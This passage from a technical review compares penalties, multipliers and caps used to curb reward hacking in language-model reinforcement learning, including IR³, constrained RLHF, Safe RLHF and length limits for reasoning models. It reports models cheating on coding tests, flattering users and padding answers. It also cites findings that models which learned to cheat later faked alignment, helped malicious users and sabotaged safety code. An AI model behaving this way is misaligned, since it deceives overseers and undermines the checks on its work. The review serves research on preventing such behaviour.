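Wu and Tang used a score from the model's own activations as the penalty. They wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences, none about coding. In each pair, one sentence describes a shortcut and the other describes an honest approach. They averaged the difference in the model's activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. An answer's exploit score measures how far its activations lie along that direction. They describe reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, but that would give every answer to a prompt the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the answer.

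They compared each score with those of the other answers to the same prompt. An answer's z is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average, and only answers with a positive z pay a penalty. They tried two forms, both applied before reward normalisation:

subtracting: reward − α · z  
multiplying: reward × (1 − α · σ(z))

Here α sets the strength and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. With α = 2, multiplying was much more effective:

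| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

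They measured hacking with the loophole open and problem-solving with it closed, so a model couldn't raise its solve rate by using the loophole. Multiplying also worked better than subtracting on two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

The arithmetic helps explain the result. Subtracting the penalty from a hack worth 3.5 with z = 1 leaves 1.5, still above the 0.5 for an honest failure. Multiplying gives 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. With α = 1, multiplying would leave 0.9, and the hack would again beat an honest failure.

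This matches Wu and Tang's results for Phi-4-mini, where hacking fell from 84.0% to 24.9% as α rose from 1 to 2, then levelled off. They call the method a discount, but at α = 2 it makes the reward for every penalised answer negative. Multiplying also does less harm to failed honest attempts that get a high score, because it removes a share of their small reward rather than a fixed amount.

A serious drawback of measuring the score relative to the group is that the penalty weakens as the exploit spreads. Suppose the score perfectly separates hacks from other answers to a prompt. If a quarter of the answers are hacks, each hack has z = 1.73 and loses about 3.5 points when the penalty is subtracted. If three-quarters are hacks, z falls to 0.58 and the loss to about 1.2 points. The multiplier behind a cap would instead get stronger as the exploit spreads. The weakening penalty may be why subtracting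 left so much hacking in place.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Beigi and colleagues also multiply the reward, as described in the last section. They first train one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model while a detector learns to recognise them. They then freeze the detector and train a new policy on the adjusted reward.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this compared with ordinary reinforcement learning as follows:

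- Sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning, with almost no loss of helpfulness.
- Average length fell from 341 to 157 tokens, compared with 142 before reinforcement learning.
- Cheating on coding tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, while the share of problems solved rose slightly. Before reinforcement learning, the model had cheated only 3.8% of the time.

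To check whether the detector itself was responsible, they instead used the same exploits to retrain the reward model. Retraining helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%.

The method tolerates detector errors because genuine answers keep so much more of their reward than exploits do. A typical exploit would have to score 11 to 15 times as high as a genuine answer to receive the higher reward after the adjustment. However, the method also partly reorders the genuine answers. Their rankings before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.75, so the policy learns less reliably which of two genuine answers is better.

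Multiplying also requires rewards with a meaningful zero. Many reward models give negative scores, and multiplying −2 by 0.05 gives −0.1, which raises the exploit's score instead of lowering it. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

### A heavier KL penalty

A developer without a detector can strengthen the KL penalty, but this also restricts useful changes. Beigi and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty removed about 25% of the increase in cheating on coding tests, but also about 42% of the improvement in problem-solving. The trade-off was better for sycophancy, where the penalty removed about 41% of the increase and 26% of the gain in helpfulness.

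A more selective KL penalty may largely avoid this drawback. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, study why a habit learned under one system prompt sometimes spreads to others. They argue that it spreads more widely when the training prompt brings out a persona similar to the model's default one. Their method uses a KL penalty to preserve a chosen reference persona during training. It cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

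This method doesn't need a separate weight for each exploit, but the developer still has to choose a reference persona that doesn't exploit the reward.

### What developers have reported

Evidence from commercial training suggests that suppressing exploits too little can have effects well beyond the original task. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Zhao and colleagues add that the hacking could persist even when prompts explicitly prohibited it.

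Zhao and colleagues describe a less serious case from OpenAI, in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures when a prompt gave the model a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the model began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. A developer who measured the exploit score only under the training prompt would have missed the spread.

OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 is more directly about the weights on reward signals. The update had made the model too sycophantic, and the company explained that a new reward signal had weakened the influence of the one that had been holding sycophancy in check.

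This can happen without anyone changing the original signal. If that signal takes 1 point from a flattering answer and nothing else rewards flattery, the model learns not to flatter. If a new signal then adds 1.5 points for the same answer, flattery earns a net 0.5 points. A fixed weight therefore needs checking whenever another part of the reward changes. With a cap on a sycophancy score, the multiplier would have risen when flattery increased, provided the developer had a reliable score.

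Developers publish very little about the weights they use. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of either signal, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or whether a modest increase in the original weight would have prevented the problem. Most public information about setting these weights comes from experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

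## Language-model experiments that set a cap

A developer who uses a cap has to decide where to set it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed using an earlier training run to find the limit. They train a model on a reward, check its quality during training with a better measure, and note the reward at which quality stops rising, which they call the proxy point. In later runs they train the model to reach that reward but not exceed it.

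Their method limits the reward itself, whereas IR³ caps a separate exploit score. Their method also needs a gold reward, at least occasionally, to find the proxy point.

### Finding the proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used about 35,000 training examples and two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

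Their gold reward averaged three measures of overlap with the human line and three of diversity, including the length of the longest output. They chose these measures because the average eventually fell when training pushed METEOR or intent too high, and they say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a limit prevents over-optimisation, but not whether readers would prefer the result.

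They first trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. For both rewards, the gold reward rose and then fell.

Combining the two rewards moved their proxy points. METEOR and intent are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the best METEOR score depends on the intent score. The joint proxy point was the highest point of a surface fitted to the gold reward across all the runs. Limits chosen this way worked better than limits found for each reward separately. The main experiments used limits of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

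This is a better way to choose a limit than taking a fixed percentage of the starting value, which is how Beigi and colleagues limit the exploit score in IR³. A developer could apply it to an exploit score by plotting gold reward against the average exploit score and setting ε to the score at which gold reward peaks. But the same measurements would help tune a fixed η, so the need for a gold reward doesn't favour either method.

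### Holding the reward at its limit

The most successful version, ξ-PPO, builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It reverses the usual roles of the reward and the KL penalty:

minimise KL(policy ‖ reference) subject to E[rewardᵢ] = limitᵢ for each reward i

Each reward has its own multiplier, which rises while the reward is below its limit and falls while the reward is above it. Because the constraint is an equality, a multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes that reward down.

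Noisy estimates can make multipliers swing widely, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The KL term gets the remaining weight, which with two rewards is 2 minus the sum of the bounded multipliers. For example, if intent is too low and has a multiplier of 0.6, while METEOR is too high and has a multiplier of −0.2, the KL term gets a weight of 1.6.

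A second version, μ-PPO, only requires each reward to reach its limit, so its multipliers stay between 0 and 1. A third, All-PPO, maximises the two rewards while keeping each at or below its limit, which makes it the closest to an ordinary cap.

### Results with GPT-2

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO both achieved a higher gold reward than PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The comparison gave both sides a similar tuning budget. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten initial runs and also used ten runs to find the proxy points.

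All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits, as intended, but did worse than the other two versions. Its multipliers and rewards could oscillate widely within a run, though the averages over five seeds don't show this. A likely reason is that All-PPO rewards and limits the same scores, so near a limit the multiplier has to cancel much of the reward's own weight. Capping a separate exploit score avoids this conflict, at least when the clean reward excludes the exploit.

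The choice of limit also mattered. With limits 10% lower, the gold reward rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With limits 10% higher, the policy couldn't satisfy the constraints without over-optimising, and the gold reward ended lower. A cap therefore needs tuning too, though this test doesn't show whether results are more sensitive to the cap than to a fixed weight.

ξ-PPO's advantage over fixed weights was clearest in longer runs. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned both methods on runs of 128,000 training steps, then ran them for three times as long with three seeds, and ξ-PPO's performance was more stable. This makes sense if the original runs stopped before the policy settled. Fixed weights chosen for a short run may work only because training ends before the rewards rise too high, whereas a limit still applies if training continues.

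Early stopping could also prevent over-optimisation, but it stops training on every reward at once. Separate limits let training continue on a reward that is still useful after another has reached its proxy point.

### Searching for limits during training

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the limits within a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that requires only the gold reward at each point it evaluates.

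With two limits, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle on a plot of METEOR against intent. Each pair's score is the gold reward of a policy trained towards those limits with ξ-PPO. The search replaces the worst pair with its reflection on the other side of the triangle. If that doesn't help, it tries a point nearer the middle, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

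The search avoided spending most of its time on impossible targets because the first triangle was close to the pretrained model's own scores and each pair could use at most one-eighth of the total training steps. The single run took 256,000 steps and around 20 hours on one GPU. Doing ten preliminary runs and a final run would take about 1.4 million steps and roughly 90 to 110 hours.

The search worked well, although some runs stopped at a local peak instead of the best one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of limits was achievable in this task, so the first triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good pair. The search might be much harder with ten exploit features, each needing its own cap.

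### Why limiting the reward is a blunt tool

A limit on the total reward doesn't distinguish exploits from real improvements. Suppose the limit is 2.8. An answer with a clean reward of 3.0 and an exploit score of 0.2 exceeds it with a total of 3.2, while a padded answer with a clean reward of 1.8 and an exploit score of 1.0 meets it exactly. A cap of 0.2 on the exploit score would allow the better answer and rule out a policy that always pads.

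In the idealised setting from earlier, ξ-PPO is also just another way to choose fixed weights. The policy with the smallest KL divergence that meets the reward limits is

reference probability × exp(w₁ · reward₁ + w₂ · reward₂), rescaled to sum to one

where the weights w₁ and w₂ take whatever values meet the limits. Ordinary training with a KL penalty gives the same formula, with each reward's weight divided by β. If there is only one reward model, setting a limit on the reward amounts to choosing β.

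In the three-answer example, the reference model's average clean reward is 1.05 and its average total reward is 1.60. Training it on the total reward up to an average of 1.80 lowers the average clean reward to 1.02. No limit on the average total reward above 1.60 helps, because padding makes up too much of the increase. Training on the clean reward instead raises the average clean reward to 1.17, with or without the exploit cap of 0.199.

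### A re-test with larger models

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO with learned reward models and a 7-billion-parameter policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold reward and trained three smaller proxy models (0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters) on its judgements. They set the limit at the most cautious proxy point from several PPO runs without a KL penalty.

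They replaced the tanh bound on the multiplier with clipping between −1 and 1. Because they used large batches, training had relatively few updates, and with tanh the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint.

The shape of tanh explains the delay. If the underlying multiplier has grown to 3, tanh gives 0.995, and the underlying value must fall to about 0.55 before the bounded value reaches 0.5. The update rule used by Moskovitz and colleagues also multiplies each step by the slope of tanh, which is only about 0.01 at 3. With clipping, the multiplier can start falling from 1 immediately. Moskovitz and colleagues had noticed the same delay and reduced it by using little momentum, so that earlier updates had less influence on later ones.

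Even with clipping, the method did poorly. The proxy reward stayed near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing, and answer lengths varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimisation begins, and they attribute the instability to the Lagrangian method.

The rule for weighting the KL term may have contributed. With one reward model, the reward is weighted by the multiplier and the KL term by 1 minus the multiplier. At a multiplier of 1, the policy trains on the reward alone, with nothing to keep it near the reference model. At −1, the KL term has a weight of 2 and training lowers the reward. Moving between these extremes could produce very different policies with similar average rewards.

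Their own method, BSPO (behavior-supported policy optimization), had the highest win rate against the initial model, ahead of ξ-PPO and the four other methods they tested. BSPO learns which tokens are likely in the reward model's training data and gives a very low value to answers containing tokens that almost never appear there. In one set of runs, the proxy model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the answers had only familiar tokens and on 58% when they contained unfamiliar ones.

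BSPO also uses a fixed penalty, but it penalises a likely cause of reward errors instead of the size of the reward. Its success suggests that what the penalty targets matters more than whether its weight adapts. However, Dai, Chen and colleagues designed BSPO and also implemented the methods they compared it with. BSPO would probably miss a familiar exploit such as padding if long answers were common in the reward model's training data.

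### Safe RLHF: an adaptive multiplier against seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the closest large test of a multiplier against fixed weights. It caps harmfulness rather than an exploit feature, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data, then maximised the average reward while capping the average cost.

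They ran this process three times, starting with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. In each round, they collected new answers and human judgements, retrained both scoring models and ran reinforcement learning again. From the second round onwards, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the current model.

According to human labels, harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Human comparisons also put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 ahead for harmlessness, which implies that it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgements gave similar gains of 245 and 268 points.

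These gains came from the whole process, including the new prompts, labels and scoring models. To test the adaptive multiplier itself, Dai, Pan and colleagues compared it with subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, which they call reward shaping.

| Fixed weight on harmfulness | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness |
| 1 or 2 | Better balance, but smaller gains than with the adaptive multiplier |
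| 5, 10 or 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness |

This result is useful evidence that a multiplier can avoid both extremes without a search over weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could do as well. In the idealised setting, some fixed weight gives the same policy as the cap, and Huang and colleagues' trained models stayed close to that theory at eight weights. A fixed weight between those in the table might have done better.

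The multiplier may also have helped by changing during training. It was higher when the average cost exceeded the cap and lower once the policy met it. In the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it. A fixed weight would have kept rewarding extra safety, because the cost can go far below zero. At a weight of 5, lowering an answer's cost from −2 to −4 adds 10 points, even if the answer was harmless to begin with.

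This advantage may be smaller for an exploit score that can't go below zero. For example, once the policy has stopped padding its answers, it can gain little more by lowering its padding score, even if the fixed penalty is large. The penalty can still suppress useful length if the score counts that as padding.

Dai, Pan and colleagues recognise that refusing everything would be safe but unhelpful. Their final model's gain in helpfulness shows that it didn't simply refuse most requests. However, the average helpfulness score can rise even if the model needlessly refuses more often, as long as its other answers improve enough. Beigi and colleagues check for needless refusals more directly by reporting IR³'s refusal rate for harmless prompts.

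### What carries over to exploit scores

The training algorithm can be used directly, with an exploit score in place of the cost. As described earlier, a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero, and the way Dai, Pan and colleagues trained the cost model could also solve that problem.

Their cost model learns from both rankings and safety labels. Suppose it gives a harmful answer a cost of 3 and a harmless answer a cost of 1. The ranking is correct, and subtracting 2 from both costs wouldn't change it. But training on the labels also pushes harmful answers towards positive costs and harmless ones towards negative costs. The part of the training loss that depends on the labels is 1.36 for costs of 3 and 1, but 0.63 for costs of 1 and −1, so training favours the second pair. Labels that mark answers as exploitative or genuine could similarly give an exploit score a meaningful zero.

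The rankings also mattered. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai, Pan and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost. An exploit detector may likewise give a better training signal if it learns how serious an exploit is as well as whether one is present.

Labelling exploits is harder than labelling harmful content, though. Annotators can often recognise instructions for a crime, but a padded answer may get a high reward because annotators preferred it. Even on safety, annotators agreed only 66.5% of the time, and the cost models ranked only 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly.

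Classifying answers as safe or harmful became harder after the first round. The first cost model was 95.6% accurate on its own test set, compared with 84.5% for the second and 85.9% for the third on theirs. The test sets changed as researchers added more difficult prompts, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the models got worse. These results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a detector's initial accuracy when setting a cap for later training.

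### Should safe answers offset unsafe ones?

Peng and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for allowing safety compensation, in which costs of −10 and 5 meet a cap of zero because they average −2.5.

Lowering the cap doesn't necessarily fix this. The policy could meet a cap of −5 by reducing the first answer's cost to −15 and leaving the harmful answer unchanged. Their own rule counts only costs above zero, which makes the average 2.5, and the policy can lower that only by changing the harmful answer.

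In the test mentioned earlier, on models that already met the average cap, their method, RePO (rectified policy optimization), improved safety where Safe RLHF hadn't. This convincingly demonstrates the problem, though it is also the most favourable test for RePO. When a model already meets an average cap, the multiplier tends towards zero, so Safe RLHF puts little pressure on the model to reduce the remaining harm.

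*Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages before penalising the excess, so the average of −2.5 in the same example is not penalised. The method therefore still allows safety compensation, which the paper accepts to avoid brittle training.

The paper mainly objects to the adaptive multiplier. If the multiplier has fallen to 0.2 while the policy was within the cap, it penalises a new violation at only 0.2 per unit until it rises again. A fixed weight of 5 applies in full as soon as the average exceeds the cap.

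"Certifiable" refers to a limit on how far the best policy can exceed the cap. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, so breaking the cap can raise the average reward by at most 10. With a penalty weight of 100, exceeding the cap by more than 0.1 incurs a penalty of more than 10, so the best policy won't do it as long as some policy meets the cap. In general, the weight must be at least the maximum reward divided by the largest acceptable excess.

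The paper uses a moderate fixed weight, which makes the guarantee much weaker. With a weight of 5 in this example, the formula guarantees only that the best policy won't exceed the cap by more than 2. The actual excess may be far smaller, since exact-penalty theory often allows a lower weight. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find.

Peng and colleagues' work has a similar gap between theory and practice. Their proof lets the multiplier grow without limit, so the penalty for exceeding the cap eventually outweighs any possible gain in reward. In practice they set an upper limit on the multiplier, so a violation that gains enough reward could still outweigh its penalty.

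Whether to limit an exploit score on every answer or only on average depends on whether the exploit is ever acceptable. If a detector can reliably identify when a coding agent alters its tests, there is no reason to let honest answers offset the cheating. For refusal phrases, a limit of zero on every answer would also penalise justified refusals, while an average cap allows some refusals. But an average cap doesn't ensure that the model refuses only dangerous requests, so the developer should either apply the cap only to harmless prompts or use a detector that takes the prompt into account.

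### Later work on guarantees

Research since Safe RLHF has mostly tried to make the constraint more dependable, with harmfulness still the usual quantity to limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the average constraint but divides training into stages. The closed form shows why this can work:

reference × exp((reward − λ · cost)/β) = [reference × exp(reward/β)] × exp(−λ · cost/β)

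Both sides need rescaling to sum to one. A developer can train on the reward first, then use the resulting model as the reference when training against the cost. The same approach could remove an exploit from a finished model without training on the reward again, although the developer would still have to choose a suitable λ for the second stage.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses uncertainty about whether the final model meets its constraint. If a developer tests 1,000 answers and finds an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 0.16, so the true average could easily be above a cap of zero. To be confident that a policy meets a cap on cost or on an exploit score, the developer has to leave a margin or collect more answers.

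*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support, and proves that two multiplier-based training algorithms converge to the best policy. The algorithms use human comparisons directly instead of fitting a reward model. The paper also covers conversations with no fixed length, which could matter for exploits that develop over several turns, such as gradually increasing flattery.

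Li and colleagues point out a practical trade-off in how far to train the policy between multiplier updates. Standard methods change it only slightly, which takes little compute but can cause oscillation. Other methods train it almost to completion, which reduces interference but takes far more compute. Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating the multiplier in advance, but their method relies on the closed form.

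*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter requirement. Every policy used during training must meet the constraints, including the slightly altered policies that some algorithms run to learn which changes people prefer. This protection has little value against padding if only the training system sees the answers. It would be more useful if people read the answers during training, or if an agent's exploit could damage a real system before the multiplier had time to rise.

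## Response length, an exploit that can be measured exactly

A program can count the tokens in a response exactly. If a penalty or cap on length fails, the cause must therefore be the penalty's weight, the level of the cap, or the fact that some answers are justifiably long, rather than an error in measuring length.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on human preferences came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and synthetic conversations (RLCD). Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

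They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin before and after training. Improvement at a given length made up 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

1 − |length / target − 1|

Simulated annotators preferred the length-trained models to the starting models 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for models trained on the learned reward. These annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model did nearly as well as the one trained on the learned reward, though its answers averaged 118 tokens rather than 230. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers averaging 141 tokens but no improvement.

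Next they tried penalising length:

reward + S · (1 − length / N)

The penalty subtracts S/N from the reward for each token, where S is the recent standard deviation of the rewards and N is a maximum length, so its weight adjusts to the scale of the reward. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward never rose. On RLCD, the penalty removed about 63% of the added length and 46% of the gain in preference. The failure on WebGPT isn't surprising, since the policy had learned almost nothing from the reward model except to write more.

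Rebalancing the comparisons so that long answers won no more often than short ones also failed to fix the WebGPT reward model. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model produces two scores, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. Extra loss terms push one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score, much as IR³ drops its flagged features.

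The quality score predicted preferences almost as well as an ordinary reward model (69.2% against 70.1%), and its rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But it was right only 45.4% of the time when people preferred the shorter answer. The published accuracies imply that it picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the annotators. This is probably because the loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, which doesn't rule out favouring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

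The experiments also tested an ordinary length penalty of 0.000001 to 0.001 points per token, which deducts between 0.0002 and 0.22 points from a typical starting answer of 220 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues' smaller penalty was 40 times the top of this range, though on a different reward scale. Penalties improved the trade-off between length and GPT-4's ratings, but ODIN got better ratings at the same length with both training algorithms tested. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

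### Four ways to limit a reasoning model

Most later work on length concerns reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so padding doesn't raise the reward unless it helps the model reach the answer. Developers limit length here to save computation, not to stop the model exploiting a learned reward. They use the same penalties and caps, though, and any loss of accuracy is a clear measure of the harm these do.

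The plainest design charges for every token:

correct − η · length

*Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) uses this as its baseline. If η is 0.001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores −1, while a near-empty wrong answer scores about 0. A model that starts out writing thousands of tokens won't give near-empty answers immediately, but training keeps moving it in that direction.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) avoids this by charging only correct answers and taking only a share of their reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes the length term, which gives a reward of the form

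correct × (1 − α · σ(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer exceeds the average length of correct answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function. With α at 0.4, the highest value tried, a correct answer always keeps at least 60% of its reward. That setting cut tokens on the training problems by up to half without lowering accuracy below where it started.

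A different approach leaves most answers alone and charges only those near the maximum length. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made this kind of penalty popular. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a version that rises in a straight line:

correct − η · clip((length − start) / (limit − start), 0, 1)

The clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. If the penalty starts at 12,000 tokens and the limit is 16,000, an answer of 14,000 tokens receives a penalty of half of η, and an answer of 11,000 receives none, even if the question was as simple as 2 + 3. This penalty stops answers from running into the limit but does little to reduce ordinary padding.

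Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the length in the prompt. They added an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, drawn at random from 100 to 4,000, and rewarded the model for hitting it:

correct − 0.0003 · |target − length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the number as a maximum:

correct × clip(α · (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

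A correct answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5. Shorter ones earn more, and slightly longer ones still beat a wrong answer.

The models' average response length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics, but was off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. The exact version scored about one percentage point below the same model trained without length targets, and it used the full budget even on easy problems. L1-Max closed that gap and often used as little as half the tokens. At least one commercial developer has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with stated budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

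The remaining design is the cap with a multiplier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limit the average length to a budget B:

reward for an answer = correct − λ · max(0, length/B − 1)

λ ← clip(λ + step · (average length/B − 1), 0, ceiling)

The penalty applies only to tokens above the budget, but the multiplier responds to the average length of all answers. The multiplier can therefore fall again once answers are short enough, unlike the one in Peng and colleagues' method.

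The usual Lagrangian method also rewards each answer for being under budget. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final scores were close to those of the run that penalised only excess length. On a second model, answers ended up averaging 3,281 tokens with the usual method and 2,119 with the excess-only penalty.

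The ceiling on λ is B/(L − B), where B is the length budget and L is the maximum length. With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is one third, so a correct answer of maximum length is penalised by exactly 1 and never ranks below a short wrong one. Penalising only the length beyond B also provably lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most B/L. For the main run, that bound allows a loss of about 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

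Su and Cardie's multiplier has an accuracy target instead of a length target:

λ ← max(0, λ + step · (accuracy − target accuracy))

It raises the penalty per token while the model is at least as accurate as before, and lowers it once accuracy drops. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) similarly shrinks the length budget while performance stays above a threshold. The developer doesn't need to guess the right length, but must be able to check the answers.

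### Fixed and adaptive penalties on the same model

Two teams trained the same model with a fixed weight and with a multiplier, changing nothing else. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formulas as LACONIC. The accuracies below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems, which differ between the teams.

| Model and target length | Penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
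|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | None | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | Fixed, 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | Fixed, 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | Fixed, 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | Fixed, 0.1 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
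| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | Fixed, 0.2 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | Fixed, 0.2 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The clearest result is on DeepScaleR, where the adaptive run and the fixed weight of 0.05 produced answers of similar length, but the adaptive run was 5.5 points more accurate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested no weights between 0.01 and 0.05, so a better fixed weight may exist. It would have to do much better than either of those to match the adaptive run, because even 0.01 gave lower accuracy and far longer answers than the adaptive run did.

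LEASH is weaker evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues tried only one fixed weight per setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs. At the 8,000-token target, the fixed and adaptive methods performed almost equally. On general reasoning questions with a 12,000-token target, the paper's table shows that the fixed weight was more accurate, at 71.2% against 70.4%, but the text attributes the higher score to the adaptive run.

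In the idealised setting from earlier, some fixed weight would match the cap. The DeepScaleR result probably differs because the multiplier, λ, changes during training. In LEASH's 1.5-billion-parameter run, λ rose for about 150 steps and had fallen almost to zero by step 450. The model first learned to be brief, then trained on accuracy with hardly any penalty. If that is what helps, a developer could get much of the benefit by switching off a fixed penalty partway through training, but neither team tested this.

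GRPO's normalisation may also be a problem for small fixed weights. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, so after normalisation a weight of 0.001 discourages long attempts as much as a weight of 0.05. This happens on problems where the model might need to think for longer, which could be why the smallest weight in the table lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and saved hardly any tokens. A multiplier that reaches exactly zero removes the problem, as does discarding prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that DAPO discards these prompts.

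Su and Cardie's comparison supports the same conclusion. Their fixed run collapsed after about 100 steps, when accuracy and length both fell sharply. The adaptive run settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, down from about 5,000, and lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. Stopping the fixed run early would have avoided the collapse, but its checkpoints were still less accurate than the adaptive model at the same length on nearly every test set.

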